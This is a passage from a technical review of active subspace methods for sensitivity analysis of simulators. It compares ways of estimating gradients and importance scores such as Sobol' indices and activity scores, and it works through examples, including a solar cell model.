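One could instead describe each function by a few parameters and analyse those, but Kundu and Wycoff point out that this can give a different number of directions. Suppose the output is the sum of the input's components along two functions h₁ and h₂, which are at right angles and have length 1. If the chosen parameters only produce inputs whose two components add up to 1, the output never changes and the parameters have no active direction. In the full function space, the gradient is h₁ + h₂ everywhere, so there is one. (Kundu and Wycoff count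 one and two directions in their version of this example, but a linear function has the same gradient everywhere and can't have two.)

### Finite differences

Some simulators have no code for computing gradients. We can estimate a gradient directly by running the model at a point, changing one input by a small step h, running it again, and dividing the change in output by h. Doing this for all m inputs takes m + 1 runs per gradient. The 28 gradients recommended for 10 inputs then take 308 runs, and the 56 for 100 inputs take 5,656. With 1,000 inputs, the total is about 83,000, which is too many for a simulator that takes an hour per run.

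The step size also affects the estimates. Constantine and Gleich repeated their ten-input test with steps of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. Their estimates were less accurate for eigenvalues smaller than the step, and in some cases showed a large gap where the true eigenvalues had none. For a quadratic ½xᵀAx and a step of h, the estimated slope for input i is too high by ½hAᵢᵢ at every point. This shifts every estimated gradient by the same vector, which adds a spurious direction to C. If the size of that addition exceeds the smallest true eigenvalues, it can lift one of them above the rest and create a false gap.

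Shrinking the step reduces this bias but amplifies any noise in the output. Wycoff and colleagues used a step of 10⁻⁴ on quadratics with one active direction. Without noise, they recovered the direction from a single gradient, which took m + 1 runs. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁵. This noise is small compared with the outputs, but it gives each slope an error of about 0.7, and the estimates became much less accurate.

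### Directions straight from inputs and outputs

The alternative that needs the fewest model runs is to fit a linear model to them and use its coefficients as the direction. Wycoff and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest gradient-free idea and note that it worked adequately on several problems. It needs slightly more than m runs, but it finds only one direction, and slopes of opposite sign cancel out.

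Sliced inverse regression can find several directions. It groups model runs with similar outputs into slices and estimates the directions from the average input in each slice. Li's theory requires that the average of all inputs sharing the same values of the active variables be a linear function of those values. Normally distributed inputs satisfy this condition whatever the directions are, but inputs distributed uniformly on a box generally don't.

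Slicing can suggest a weak second direction that doesn't exist, as it does for the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) on a square. The slice with the highest outputs contains only points near the corner (1, 1), so the mean of those points lies along the diagonal and not along (0.7, 0.3). With very thin slices, the leading eigenvector is still correct, but the second eigenvalue is 7% of the first when it should be zero.

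Symmetry causes a more serious failure. In the three-input quadratic, x and −x always have the same output, so each slice contains both and its average is zero. Neither sliced inverse regression nor a straight-line fit finds any direction, no matter how many runs the analyst adds. The gradient method finds x₁ easily because it squares the slopes.

### Gaussian processes and splines

A surrogate can supply the missing gradients. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and uses a formula, the kernel, to specify how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. After n runs, it gives a prediction and an uncertainty for the output at every input, and for the slopes too. Analysts had previously estimated C by taking finite differences on such a surrogate at random points. Wycoff and colleagues replaced this with an exact formula:

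Cᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ − tr(K⁻¹Wᵢⱼ) + uᵀK⁻¹WᵢⱼK⁻¹u.

Here u lists the n outputs, and K contains the covariances between the runs. Wᵢⱼ averages products of the kernel's slopes with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ, Eᵢⱼ is the average slope product expected before any runs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last term comes from the predicted slopes, and the other two measure the remaining uncertainty about them. With no runs, only E is left. If the kernel treats all directions alike, E's eigenvalues are equal, with no gap to indicate an active subspace, so the estimate can miss one when there are too few runs.

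The formula assumes a smooth function, but the runs need not follow ρ, so an analyst can reuse runs made for another purpose. The averages have closed forms for several common kernels, but inverting K takes time proportional to n³. Wycoff and colleagues also consider unmodified Gaussian processes unsuitable for more than a few tens of inputs. In a test with 1,000 runs of 0.1 sin(20x₁) − 4x₂² on the unit square, they obtained eigenvalues of 13.63 and 1.30, while direct calculation gives 21.3 and 2.0. The ratio is right, but both values are about a third too low, perhaps because the output was rescaled.

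The analyst can also use the formula to choose the next run. For a candidate input, the Gaussian process predicts the output with an error proportional to Z, a standard normal variable. Running the model there would change each entry of C by α + βZ + γZ², which has variance β² + 2γ². The analyst can calculate these coefficients before the run. Wycoff and colleagues pick the input with the largest variance across the entries, run the model there, update the surrogate and repeat.

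Three criteria for choosing runs were tested on 50 random quadratic functions for each of 2, 5 and 8 inputs, starting from 5m runs and adding 10m more. The two criteria that used every entry of the matrix C clearly did better than random choices. The third used only the diagonal, which contains no information about combinations of inputs, and was sometimes barely better than random. On a ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, using the criteria helped most when few runs were allowed.

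Other surrogates allow exact calculation too. Rumsey, Francom and Vander Wiel (2023), in *Discovering active subspaces for high-dimensional computer models*, derive a closed form for splines, which here are sums of terms that each multiply together simple functions of single inputs:

f̂(x) = Σ_b c_b h_b1(x₁) h_b2(x₂) … h_bm(xₘ).

Differentiating with respect to one input changes only one factor in each term. If the inputs are independent, the average of a product of such terms is a product of one-dimensional averages. The analyst can therefore compute every entry of C from one-dimensional integrals, without inverting an n × n matrix. The amount of computation depends on the number of pairs of terms in the spline.

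### Regression trees

A regression tree repeatedly splits the input region on one variable at a time and predicts the average output within each final box. Its prediction is constant inside every box, so its own gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, recovers gradients from the splits instead. If a split on xᵢ divides a box of width w, the estimated slope is

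2 × (average output on the right − average output on the left) / w.

The factor of 2 appears because the centres of the two parts are w/2 apart, wherever the split falls. Each smaller box keeps the slopes estimated for the box that contains it and updates only the slope for the variable it splits on. C is the sum of the boxes' gradient products, weighted by each box's probability under ρ.

Wycoff proves that the estimate converges for functions with continuous gradients if both the tree's depth and the number of runs per box keep growing. The proof assumes that the tree alternates between variables, which ordinary trees may not do. Depth is the main limitation. A tree 20 levels deep can have a million boxes, but the path to any one box splits on at most 20 variables, so the estimated slopes for all other variables are zero there. If a model with 100 inputs responds to all of them everywhere,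 no feasible tree will recover its gradient.

The method did well on problems where this limitation matters less. On a cosine of one linear combination of 2, 3 or 4 inputs, with up to 10,000 runs, the tree gave most of the best trade-offs between computing time and accuracy. The Gaussian process and a polynomial method became so slow that Wycoff stopped them at 150 runs. On problems with 10, 50 and 100 inputs, only three of which mattered, the tree was both faster and more accurate than a neural network, though Wycoff tried only one network design.

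Wycoff also added the tree's directions as extra variables in eight prediction tasks. For trees of depth 8, this cut the error from 0.862 to 0.586 on a dataset called kin40k, but only from 0.395 to 0.392 on one about superconductors. The results were much less promising when he changed the tasks to predicting whether the output was above or below its median.

### Training the projection with a neural network

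An analyst can assume that the model is a ridge function and fit its directions and profile together, without estimating C. In *Deep Active Subspaces*, Bilionis and Tripathy (2019) fit f(x) ≈ g(Wᵀx), where g is a neural network and W has d columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. Ordinary training would break this constraint, so they train an unconstrained matrix Q and compute W from it by the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes from each column its overlap with the earlier ones and rescales the result to length 1. Every step is differentiable, so standard training adjusts Q and the network's weights at the same time.

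With 20 inputs and one true direction, 50 slightly noisy runs gave a root mean squared error of 0.040, measured in standard deviations of the output. With two directions and 100 runs, the error was 0.029. Bilionis and Tripathy also compared their network with the gradient-based method on 250 runs of a differential equation with 100 inputs, keeping one direction. When the equation's coefficient varied smoothly, the error was 0.092 with the network and 0.044 with gradients. When it varied rapidly, the error was 0.236 with the network and 0.173 with gradients.

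The gradient-based method was more accurate both times, although Bilionis and Tripathy describe the comparison as favourable in their abstract. But the network used no gradients, and its error of 0.092 still leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained. Finite differences would have needed 101 runs per gradient, so 250 runs would have been enough for only two.

The analyst must choose d before training, and training produces no eigenvalues whose gaps could guide the choice. Comparing several values of d requires training a network for each.

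| Method | What it needs | Main assumption or limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled exact gradients | About αk log(m) gradients at inputs drawn from ρ | The sample must include the steep regions | All of C |
| Finite differences | m + 1 runs per gradient | Little noise and a suitable step size | All of C |
| Straight-line fit | Slightly more than m runs | Opposite slopes cancel | One direction |
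| Sliced inverse regression | Runs drawn from ρ | Linear condition on ρ; fails for symmetric functions | Several directions |
| Gaussian process | Runs anywhere | Smooth function, a few tens of inputs, n³ computing time | All of C |
| Splines | Runs and a fitted spline | Independent inputs | All of C |
| Regression tree | Many runs | Few inputs matter at each point | All of C |
| Deep active subspace | Runs and network training | Ridge function with d chosen beforehand | d directions |

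### The surrogate's directions may not be the model's

Directions estimated from Gaussian processes, splines, trees, networks or Recursive Feature Machines (covered in a later section) are those of the surrogate. A surrogate that predicts outputs well can still have the wrong slopes. The earlier example x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂) has a large second eigenvalue because its ripple is steep, though small. A smooth surrogate that returns just x₁ predicts the output almost perfectly, but its second eigenvalue is zero. Conversely, if the true model is x₁ and an overfitted surrogate adds the ripple, the prediction error is still low, but the analyst will find a second direction that the model doesn't have.

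Losing the ripple is harmless for predicting the output, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know which small changes in the inputs could shift the output sharply.

Experiments can have the same weakness. Wycoff and colleagues tested their method on a Covid-19 simulator for Minnesota whose death counts were too imprecise for finite differences. They treated a three-dimensional subspace from a Gaussian process fitted to 2,000 runs as the truth. The test therefore shows how quickly a surrogate fitted to few runs approaches one fitted to many, but not whether either matches the simulator. Their wing-weight test is stronger evidence because its reference directions came from finite differences on the function itself.

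An analyst can check a surrogate's directions against the original model. Plotting the model's outputs against the proposed active variables shows whether those variables predict the outputs. To test a direction w along which the surrogate is flat, the analyst can run the model at new inputs x and again at x + hw. This takes two runs per point, regardless of the number of inputs, and a large change in output means that the surrogate has missed variation along w.

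## How are directions turned into importance scores for single inputs?

People who use a model usually want to know which individual inputs to measure more carefully and which they can fix at a nominal value. An active direction doesn't show this directly, because it mixes the inputs. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, ask what a climate scientist should do on learning that three times a cloud parameter plus twice a radiation parameter is an important combination. They propose the activity score, which condenses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of C into one number per input. Analysts already had several such scores, and different scores can rank the same inputs differently.

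### Shares of the output variance

The most widely used scores come from Ilya Sobol'. If the inputs are independent and f has finite variance, f is the sum of a constant, a function of each single input, a function of each pair of inputs that adds what the single-input functions miss, and so on up to all m inputs. These pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Var(f). The main index of xᵢ is the share of Var(f) that comes from the function of xᵢ alone. The total index, τᵢ, is the share that comes from all the pieces that involve xᵢ.

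The function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, has a variance of 0.2333. Constantine and colleagues give the values 0.1915 and 0.0361 for it, which are the variances of the two single-input functions. Dividing them by 0.2333 gives main indices of 0.821 for x₁ and 0.155 for x₂. The remaining 2.4% of the variance comes from an interaction between the inputs. Both total indices, 0.845 and 0.179, include this interaction, so they add up to more than 1.

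The difference between main and total indices can be much larger. For f = x₁x₂ on the same square, changing x₁ has no effect on average, because x₂ is negative as often as it is positive. The same holds for x₂, so both main indices are 0, although both total indices are 1. Analysts use total indices to decide which inputs to fix, because fixing every input with a small main index would here fix both inputs and remove all the variation.

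The total index also has a simple formula,

τᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f)),

where x′ is the same as x except for a fresh, independent draw of xᵢ. Estimating it takes no gradients, but for all m inputs it takes m + 1 runs per sampled point.

### Mean squared slopes

The derivative-based measure is the average squared slope with respect to one input:

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

The scores νᵢ are the diagonal entries of C, so estimating C also gives estimates of them. Each gradient contributes to the scores of all m inputs, so estimating νᵢ takes much less computation than estimating τᵢ when the simulator computes its own gradients.

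The two scores are related by the Poincaré inequality from the earlier section on error bounds. The total index of xᵢ is the variance left in the output when every other input is held fixed, averaged over those other inputs and divided by Var(f). With the others fixed, f is a function of one variable. For a variable that is uniform between −1 and 1, its variance is at most 4/π² times its mean squared slope, so

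τᵢ ≤ (4/π²) νᵢ / Var(f).

In the exponential example, ν₁ = 0.707 and ν₂ = 0.130. The bound for x₁ is 1.23, which is useless because no share of the variance can exceed 1. The bound for x₂ is 0.226, and the true value is 0.179. An analyst who knew only the slopes and the variance could therefore conclude that fixing x₂ would affect less than a quarter of the variance.

*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes this use as a way to screen inputs with little computation, and notes that it works well only if the constant is accurate. The constant depends on each input's distribution. In *Global Activity Scores*, Yue and Ökten (2025) quote a general formula for it, four times the square of the largest value of min(F, 1 − F)/p, where p is the input's density and F is its cumulative distribution function. For an input uniform between −1 and 1 this gives 4, about ten times the best possible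 constant. Using 4 would raise the bound for x₂ from 0.226 to 2.23, which is too large to be of any use for screening.

### Activity scores

The activity score adds up an input's squared weights in the first n eigenvectors, multiplying each by its eigenvalue:

αᵢ(n) = λ₁wᵢ₁² + … + λₙwᵢₙ²,

where wᵢⱼ is the i-th entry of eigenvector wⱼ. An input scores highly if it has a large weight in a direction along which the output changes a lot. The exponential example has λ₁ = 0.837 and w₁ = (0.919, 0.394), so the scores are 0.837 × 0.919² = 0.707 and 0.837 × 0.394² = 0.130.

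These are exactly ν₁ and ν₂. Since C = WΛWᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, its i-th diagonal entry is the same sum taken over all m eigenvectors. No term is negative, so stopping early can only lower the sum:

αᵢ(n) ≤ νᵢ, with equality when n = m.

In the example the second eigenvalue is zero, so stopping after one direction loses nothing. In general, the omitted terms are at most λₙ₊₁ times the sum of the remaining squared weights, and that sum is at most 1 because each row of W has length 1. Combining this with the bound on the total index gives

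τᵢ ≤ (4/π²) (αᵢ(n) + λₙ₊₁) / Var(f).

An input with a small activity score therefore contributes little variance, as long as the next eigenvalue is small too. (Constantine and Diaz print the constant as 1/(4π²), which can't be right. For f = x₁ the total index is 1, but their formula would limit it to 0.076.)

| Score for exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Main Sobol' index | 0.821 | 0.155 |
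| Total Sobol' index | 0.845 | 0.179 |
| Mean squared slope ν | 0.707 | 0.130 |
| Activity score, n = 1 | 0.707 | 0.130 |
| Slope-based bound on the total index | 1.23 | 0.226 |

Activity scores are truncated versions of νᵢ, and Constantine and Diaz don't claim that they are better. They point out that νᵢ takes a comparable number of gradients and no eigenvectors. They conjecture, but do not prove, that activity scores may need fewer samples. The scores are most clearly useful to an analyst who has already found an active subspace and wants to know what it implies for each input. The eigenvector is worth keeping alongside the scores, because squaring its entries removes their signs. If two inputs have weights of opposite sign, raising one tends to raise the output and raising the other tends to lower it.

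Truncation can also change the ranking. Constantine and Diaz tested the scores on a seven-input formula for the time a piston takes to complete one cycle. The largest eigenvalue gap came after the first eigenvalue, so they set n = 1. Three of the inputs, a pressure and two temperatures, had total indices of 0.0013 or less.

| Piston input | Total index τ | Mean squared slope ν | Activity score, n = 1 |
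|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | 0.5994 | 0.0449 | 0.0437 |
| Initial gas volume | 0.3528 | 0.0265 | 0.0231 |
| Spring coefficient | 0.0669 | 0.0040 | 0.0007 |
| Piston weight | 0.0509 | 0.0032 | 0.0018 |

All three scores identify the same two dominant inputs. The activity score reverses the third and fourth, although Constantine and Diaz call the rankings consistent. The first eigenvector accounts for less than 20% of the spring coefficient's mean squared slope. The reversal matters little here because both inputs are minor, but it shows that a low activity score may only mean that n was too small.

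If C has no eigenvalue gap, the scores can be arbitrary. For f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, both eigenvalues are 1/3 and every direction is an eigenvector. With n = 1, if the computer returns the x₁ axis, the scores are 1/3 and 0, although the two inputs are interchangeable. If it returns the diagonal, both scores are 1/6.

Analysts choose n in different ways. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) lists rules based on the largest gap between eigenvalues, a fixed share of the eigenvalue total, and the error of a fitted surrogate. Two analysts with the same gradients can therefore publish different scores. Estimating C precisely doesn't remove this difference. In *Interpolation in Polynomial Spaces of p-Degree*, Hofmann, Wicaksono and Hecht (2025) fit polynomials to the piston formula and two other benchmarks and integrate the slope products exactly, but they must still choose n before ranking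 the inputs.

### When steep inputs don't matter

A steep function need not vary much. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂),

with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. This is the rippled function from the second section with a ripple ten times as fast. The slope with respect to x₁ is always 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), whose square averages 50. By this measure x₂ is 50 times as important as x₁, yet it contributes only 0.015% of the variance.

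The activity score is even more misleading. The leading eigenvector points almost exactly along x₂, so with n = 1 the scores are about 0 for x₁ and 50 for x₂. An analyst who fixed x₁ because of its low score would discard nearly all the variation in the output. The inequalities still hold. The bound on τ₂ is about 61, which allows any value up to 1, and the bound on τ₁ includes λ₂ = 1 because the discarded direction may matter. The theory guarantees only these upper limits, so the scores shouldn't be read as a ranking.

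As with the slower ripple, x₂ still matters for small changes in the inputs. A step of 0.001 in x₂ can shift the output by nearly 0.01, about ten times as much as the same step in x₁.

### Global activity scores

Yue and Ökten's global activity score replaces slopes with changes over longer steps. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw two independent inputs, z and v, from ρ.
2. For each i, replace zᵢ with vᵢ, leave the other inputs alone, and divide the change in output by vᵢ − zᵢ.
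3. Put these m ratios into a vector D, and average DDᵀ over many draws. The result takes the place of C.
4. Compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and combine them as in the activity score.

Yue and Ökten (2023) use the same matrix in *The Global Active Subspace Method* and point out that it is closely related to Sobol' indices. Without the division by vᵢ − zᵢ, the diagonal entries divided by 2 Var(f) would be exactly the total Sobol' indices. Dividing by vᵢ − zᵢ turns the change in f into a rate, so a large change over a short step still counts heavily.

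For the rippled function, the global scores with both eigenvectors included are about 1 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂. The ranking is now right, although x₂ still scores far higher than its share of the variance justifies. The ripple's mean squared slope grows with the square of its frequency, but its global score grows only in proportion to the frequency. Above a frequency of about 6,400, x₂ would rank first by global score too.

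Yue and Ökten also test a function that Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko built to show how slopes can mislead. The function is the sum of four inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1 and measured from its midpoint, plus an interaction term, 50(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵. That term is steep in x₂ when x₂ is near 0 or 1. The slopes and global scores below follow directly from the formula, with all four eigenvectors included.

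| Input | Total index | Mean squared slope | Global activity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| x₂ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 1.58 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.237 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the variance, but the mean squared slope of x₂ is 2.7 times that of x₁. The global score of x₂ is only 1.3 times that of x₁.

The noisy test uses ten inputs, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the function

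z₁ + 2z₂ + … + 10z₁₀ + 10(z₁z₂ − z₉z₁₀) + kε,

where ε is a fresh standard normal error in every run. Without noise, the activity scores and global activity scores were virtually identical. They had to be, because this function is linear in each input separately, so its average rate of change over any step equals its slope. With k = 0.01, the slope-based scores no longer resembled the total indices, but the global scores with all ten eigenvectors were almost indistinguishable from them. With k = 0.1, the slope-based scores failed to identify the important inputs, while the global scores misplaced only two of the ten. With k = 1, the global scores deteriorated too and greatly overstated the least important inputs.

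Much of this advantage comes from the length of the step. Yue and Ökten estimated slopes from pairs of runs only 0.001 apart. With k = 0.01, the noise adds 2 × 0.01²/0.001² = 200 to every mean squared slope, while the true values range from 9 to 108. With a step of 0.1, the noise would have added only 0.02, and a longer step causes no bias for a function that is linear in each input. The slope-based scores failed largely because the step was short, so the test doesn't show that they must fail on noisy models.

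Short steps also affect the global score. If each run has its own independent error, the change in output doesn't shrink as vᵢ approaches zᵢ, and the exact average of the squared ratio is infinite. The estimates stay finite because Yue and Ökten calculate the average over vᵢ with a five-point rule, which never places vᵢ closer to zᵢ than about 5% of the distance from zᵢ to the edge of the range.

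Jumps cause a similar difficulty. Suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so both ν and the activity score are zero even though x completely determines the output. The global score is infinite, because pairs of points close together on opposite sides of the jump have arbitrarily large ratios. Yue and Ökten's proof that their matrix exists assumes bounded, continuous first derivatives, and their 2025 tests don't include a function with a jump. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) extends the matrix C to such functions. With suitable scaling, the extended matrix measures the squared sizes of the jumps, weighted by how probable inputs are where the jumps occur.

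Yue and Ökten's most practical test uses a standard model of an electrical grid with 14 nodes. The inputs are the power at each node, with a standard deviation equal to half its mean, and the output is the voltage at node 9. Node 4 had the second-largest total index, 0.22, but its share of the summed slope-based scores was at most 0.00003, so other inputs must have had far larger slopes. Yue and Ökten attribute this to the wide input distributions, though small errors in the solver, magnified by the short step, could have a similar effect. The six inputs with the highest global scores also had the highest total indices, in nearly the same order.

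A global score takes about 10m + 1 runs per sampled point, against m + 1 for the total indices. Yue and Ökten kept the comparison fair by using a tenth as many points for the global scores, so that the numbers of runs were similar (141,000 and 150,000 for the grid). But with that many runs, an analyst could compute the total indices, which are the standard they use to judge the other scores. In the noisy test, the older Morris measure, which averages the absolute sizes of coarse finite differences taken one input at a time, was at least as robust as the global scores. An analyst who only wants a ranking therefore has little reason to prefer global activity scores, whose main extra benefit is a set of directions.

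The theoretical guarantee for global scores is also weaker. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, steps can be as long as 2, and the total index is at most 2/Var(f) times the global score with all eigenvectors included. In the exponential example, the global scores are 0.626 and 0.127, so the bounds are 5.4 for x₁ and 1.09 for x₂. Neither bound is informative, because a total index cannot exceed 1, whereas the slope-based bound for x₂ was informative. For quadratic functions of independent standard normal inputs, however, Yue and Ökten prove that the global score divided by Var(f) equals the total index.

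### Changing the units

Slopes have units, so changing the unit of an input changes its slope. Suppose the original inputs x are related to new ones by x = Su, where S is an invertible matrix. The model as a function of u is f(Su), and by the chain rule its gradient is Sᵀ∇f. The new gradient matrix is therefore

E[(Sᵀ∇f)(Sᵀ∇f)ᵀ] = Sᵀ E[∇f ∇fᵀ] S = SᵀCS.

For f = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in metres, every entry of C is 1, the leading direction is the diagonal (1, 1), and both inputs have an activity score of 1. Measuring x₁ in centimetres instead gives x₁ = 0.01u₁, so S is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The new matrix has rows (0.0001, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Its leading direction is (0.01, 1), which is 44° from the diagonal and almost parallel to the second axis. The change of units alone lowers the first input's score from 1 to 0.0001.

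The active variable is still the same after this change. In the new units it is proportional to 0.01u₁ + x₂, which is the sum of the two lengths in metres. The same is true of any exact ridge function, because changing units does not change the directions along which the output stays constant. But when the discarded eigenvalues are not zero, units can determine which directions the analyst keeps. The quadratic ½(3x₁² + 0.3x₂² + 0.1x₃²) has eigenvalues of 3, 0.03 and 0.0033. If we measure x₂ in a unit 100 times larger, its eigenvalue becomes 300 and x₂ replaces x₁ as the leading direction.

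Total Sobol' indices avoid this problem because, as *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* notes, they stay the same after a change of variables. The formula based on redrawing an input compares outputs without dividing by the change in the input, so relabelling the values of a single input has no effect on the index.

Constantine and Diaz avoid the dependence on units by rescaling every input to run from −1 to 1. Taking logarithms of positive inputs also works, because a change of unit then only adds a constant, which does not change the slopes. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017) uses logarithms to connect active subspaces to dimensional analysis, the study of which combinations of physical quantities have no units.

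When inputs are rescaled to a common range, their scores no longer depend on the units, but they do depend on the original ranges chosen. In the piston formula, surface area varies fourfold, from 0.005 to 0.020 square metres, while the ambient temperature varies only from 290 to 296 kelvin. The temperature's score of nearly zero therefore means that it makes little difference within those six degrees, though it could matter more over a wider range. Total indices also depend on the ranges. If f = x₁ + x₂ and the range of x₁ is ten times as wide as that of x₂, the total indices are 0.99 and 0.01.

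### Changing the input distribution

The scores also depend on the rest of ρ, including where each range is centred. For f = x₁x₂ with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, C has 1/3 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are equal and no direction is preferred. If x₂ instead runs from 4 to 6, the diagonal entries become 25.3 and 0.33, and there is one active direction, along x₁. The total index of x₁ stays at 1, while that of x₂ falls from 1 to 0.013. The first diagonal entry, which is the mean squared slope in x₁, rises even though the distribution of x₁ is unchanged, because that slope equals x₂.

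*Improved multifidelity Monte Carlo estimators based on normalizing flows and dimensionality reduction* (2023) notes that the input distribution is often a modelling choice made without enough data to determine it. An analyst can then recompute the scores under several plausible distributions and check whether the conclusions change. For slope-based scores, this may not require new model runs, because the analyst can reweight the existing gradients if the original sample covers the new distribution.

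### Correlated inputs

Most of the formulas above assume independent inputs. Correlation affects the scores in different ways. As an extreme example, let f = x₁ and let x₂ be an input that the model ignores. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.99.

The slopes are 1 and 0 everywhere, so the mean squared slopes and activity scores are also 1 and 0, which correctly shows that the model uses only x₁. The main index is the share of the output's variance that one can predict from a single input. It is 1 for x₁ and 0.98 for x₂, because knowing x₂ almost determines x₁. The total index of x₁ depends on how the analyst redraws x₁. If the new value comes from the distribution of x₁ given x₂, it stays close to the old one, and the total index is only 0.02. If the new value is drawn independently of x₂, the index is 1, but most of the runs then use combinations of inputs that ρ almost never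 produces. Global activity scores have the same problem because computing them also involves redrawing one input at a time.

Slope-based scores also have a weakness, since they don't account for which changes in the inputs occur. With the same correlated inputs, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have a mean squared slope of 1 for each input. But x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.98 and x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 0.02, because the two inputs nearly always move together.

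The rule for changing units can correct this. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x, we can choose S so that SSᵀ = Σ and write x = Su, where the entries of u are independent standard normal variables. The only nonzero eigenvalue of SᵀCS is then 3.98 for the sum and 0.02 for the difference, as it should be. But the scores now belong to the entries of u rather than to the original inputs. A common choice is to set u₁ = x₁ and make u₂ the part of x₂ that we can't predict from x₁. For the sum, u₁ then gets 99.5% of the total score. Listing the inputs in the opposite order gives x₂ the same advantage.

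Yue and Ökten suggest two ways to extend their scores to dependent inputs. One is to transform the inputs into independent variables, which raises this question of order. The other is to use a Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each input adds over all possible orders. Averaging treats the two inputs of the sum equally, but it can hide that one of them adds almost nothing once the other is known. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) concerns the inequalities themselves, for a family of distributions that allows dependence. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still list highly correlated inputs among the conditions under which standard explanation methods work poorly.

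### Discrete inputs

Palar and colleagues name models that mix continuous and discrete inputs as another open problem. A discrete input might be the number of pumps in a system or a choice between three materials. The model has no slope with respect to such an input, so C, νᵢ and the activity scores are undefined for it. Constantine and Diaz therefore require continuous inputs.

Treating a count as a continuous number doesn't necessarily help. If the code rounds the input to a whole number, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the input appears irrelevant. If the analyst interpolates between whole numbers, the slopes depend partly on the interpolation.

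Total Sobol' indices work for discrete inputs without any change, because a material can be redrawn as easily as a temperature. The global activity score assumes a continuous distribution, because two draws of a discrete input can be equal, which leaves zero divided by zero. An analyst could average only over unequal draws, but the score would then depend on the numbers used to code the options. Coding a switch as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1 would divide its score by 100. With three materials coded 1, 2 and 3, even their order would matter, because the step from the first to the third would count as twice as long as the step from the first to the second.

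## Do models in science and engineering have few active directions?

Engineers have found one or two dominant directions in models of solar cells, diffusion, power generators and fluid flow, including one model with 100 inputs. Other models need many more directions. Researchers mostly publish their successes, so nobody knows what share of models has only a few dominant directions.

### A solar cell with one dominant direction

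The solar cell model mentioned at the start has only five inputs, but it shows how much an analyst can learn from one direction. The model treats the cell as a source of current connected to a diode and two resistances. Its current I and voltage V satisfy

I = I_L − I_S[exp((V + I·R_S)/(q·V_th)) − 1] − (V + I·R_S)/R_P,

where I_L is the current that light generates and V_th is a constant, about 0.0257 volts at 25°C. The output is the cell's maximum power, which is the largest value of I × V that this equation allows.

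Constantine and colleagues chose input ranges typical of 2 cm² silicon cells. They took the logarithm of the diode's saturation current I_S, which spans four orders of magnitude, and rescaled every input to the range −1 to 1. They estimated the gradient by finite differences at 1,000 random points, which took 6,000 model runs and about three minutes on a laptop.

| Input | Range | Weight in w₁ | Total Sobol' index | Weight from a simple formula |
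|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-circuit current I_SC | 0.060–0.240 A | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Saturation current I_S | 2.2×10⁻¹¹–2.2×10⁻⁷ A | −0.42 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Diode ideality factor q | 1–2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Series resistance R_S | 0.17–0.67 Ω | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Parallel resistance R_P | 94–375 Ω | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The first eigenvalue was nearly ten times the second, and the bootstrap intervals were narrow. Eigenvalues are mean squared slopes, so the output is typically about three times as steep along the first direction as along the second, which makes the first dominant but leaves the second some effect.

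In the summary plot, maximum power rose steadily with the active variable. A second plot, with two active variables, showed that power changed mainly along the first. An engineer who wants the most powerful cell can therefore maximize the active variable instead of searching a five-dimensional space. The signs of the weights show that this means raising the short-circuit current, ideality factor and parallel resistance, and lowering the saturation current and series resistance. The Sobol' indices don't show whether to raise or lower an input, and they would justify dropping only the two resistances, which leaves three inputs.

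Constantine and colleagues explain the large weight on the short-circuit current through the physics. Raising it increases the current at maximum power roughly in proportion, and the voltage logarithmically. A short calculation accounts for the other weights too. If no current flows and we ignore the resistances, the equation gives a voltage of about

V = q·V_th·ln(I_SC/I_S).

Multiplying this by I_SC and subtracting the losses in the two resistances, I_SC²R_S and V²/R_P, gives a rough formula for the power. The last column of the table shows the direction of this formula's gradient at the centre of the rescaled ranges. It is close to the direction from the 6,000 runs, so in this case a physicist can check what the weights mean.

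The input ranges matter as much as the physics. Constantine and colleagues attribute the resistances' small weights to their relatively narrow ranges. They also point out that almost any smooth model has a nearly one-dimensional active subspace if the ranges are small enough, because it is then nearly linear. For example, f = x₁ + x₂² has eigenvalues of 1 and 1.33 when both inputs run from −1 to 1. When they run from −0.1 to 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.013, which looks like a large gap. Narrow ranges are less likely to explain the solar cell's gap, because the saturation current and ideality factor covered about the widest ranges possible for silicon. The study doesn't include a surrogate, so it gives no prediction error.

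### One hundred inputs to a differential equation

The test case that Constantine and colleagues used when they developed the theory has far more inputs. It is the equation

−∇·(a∇u) = 1

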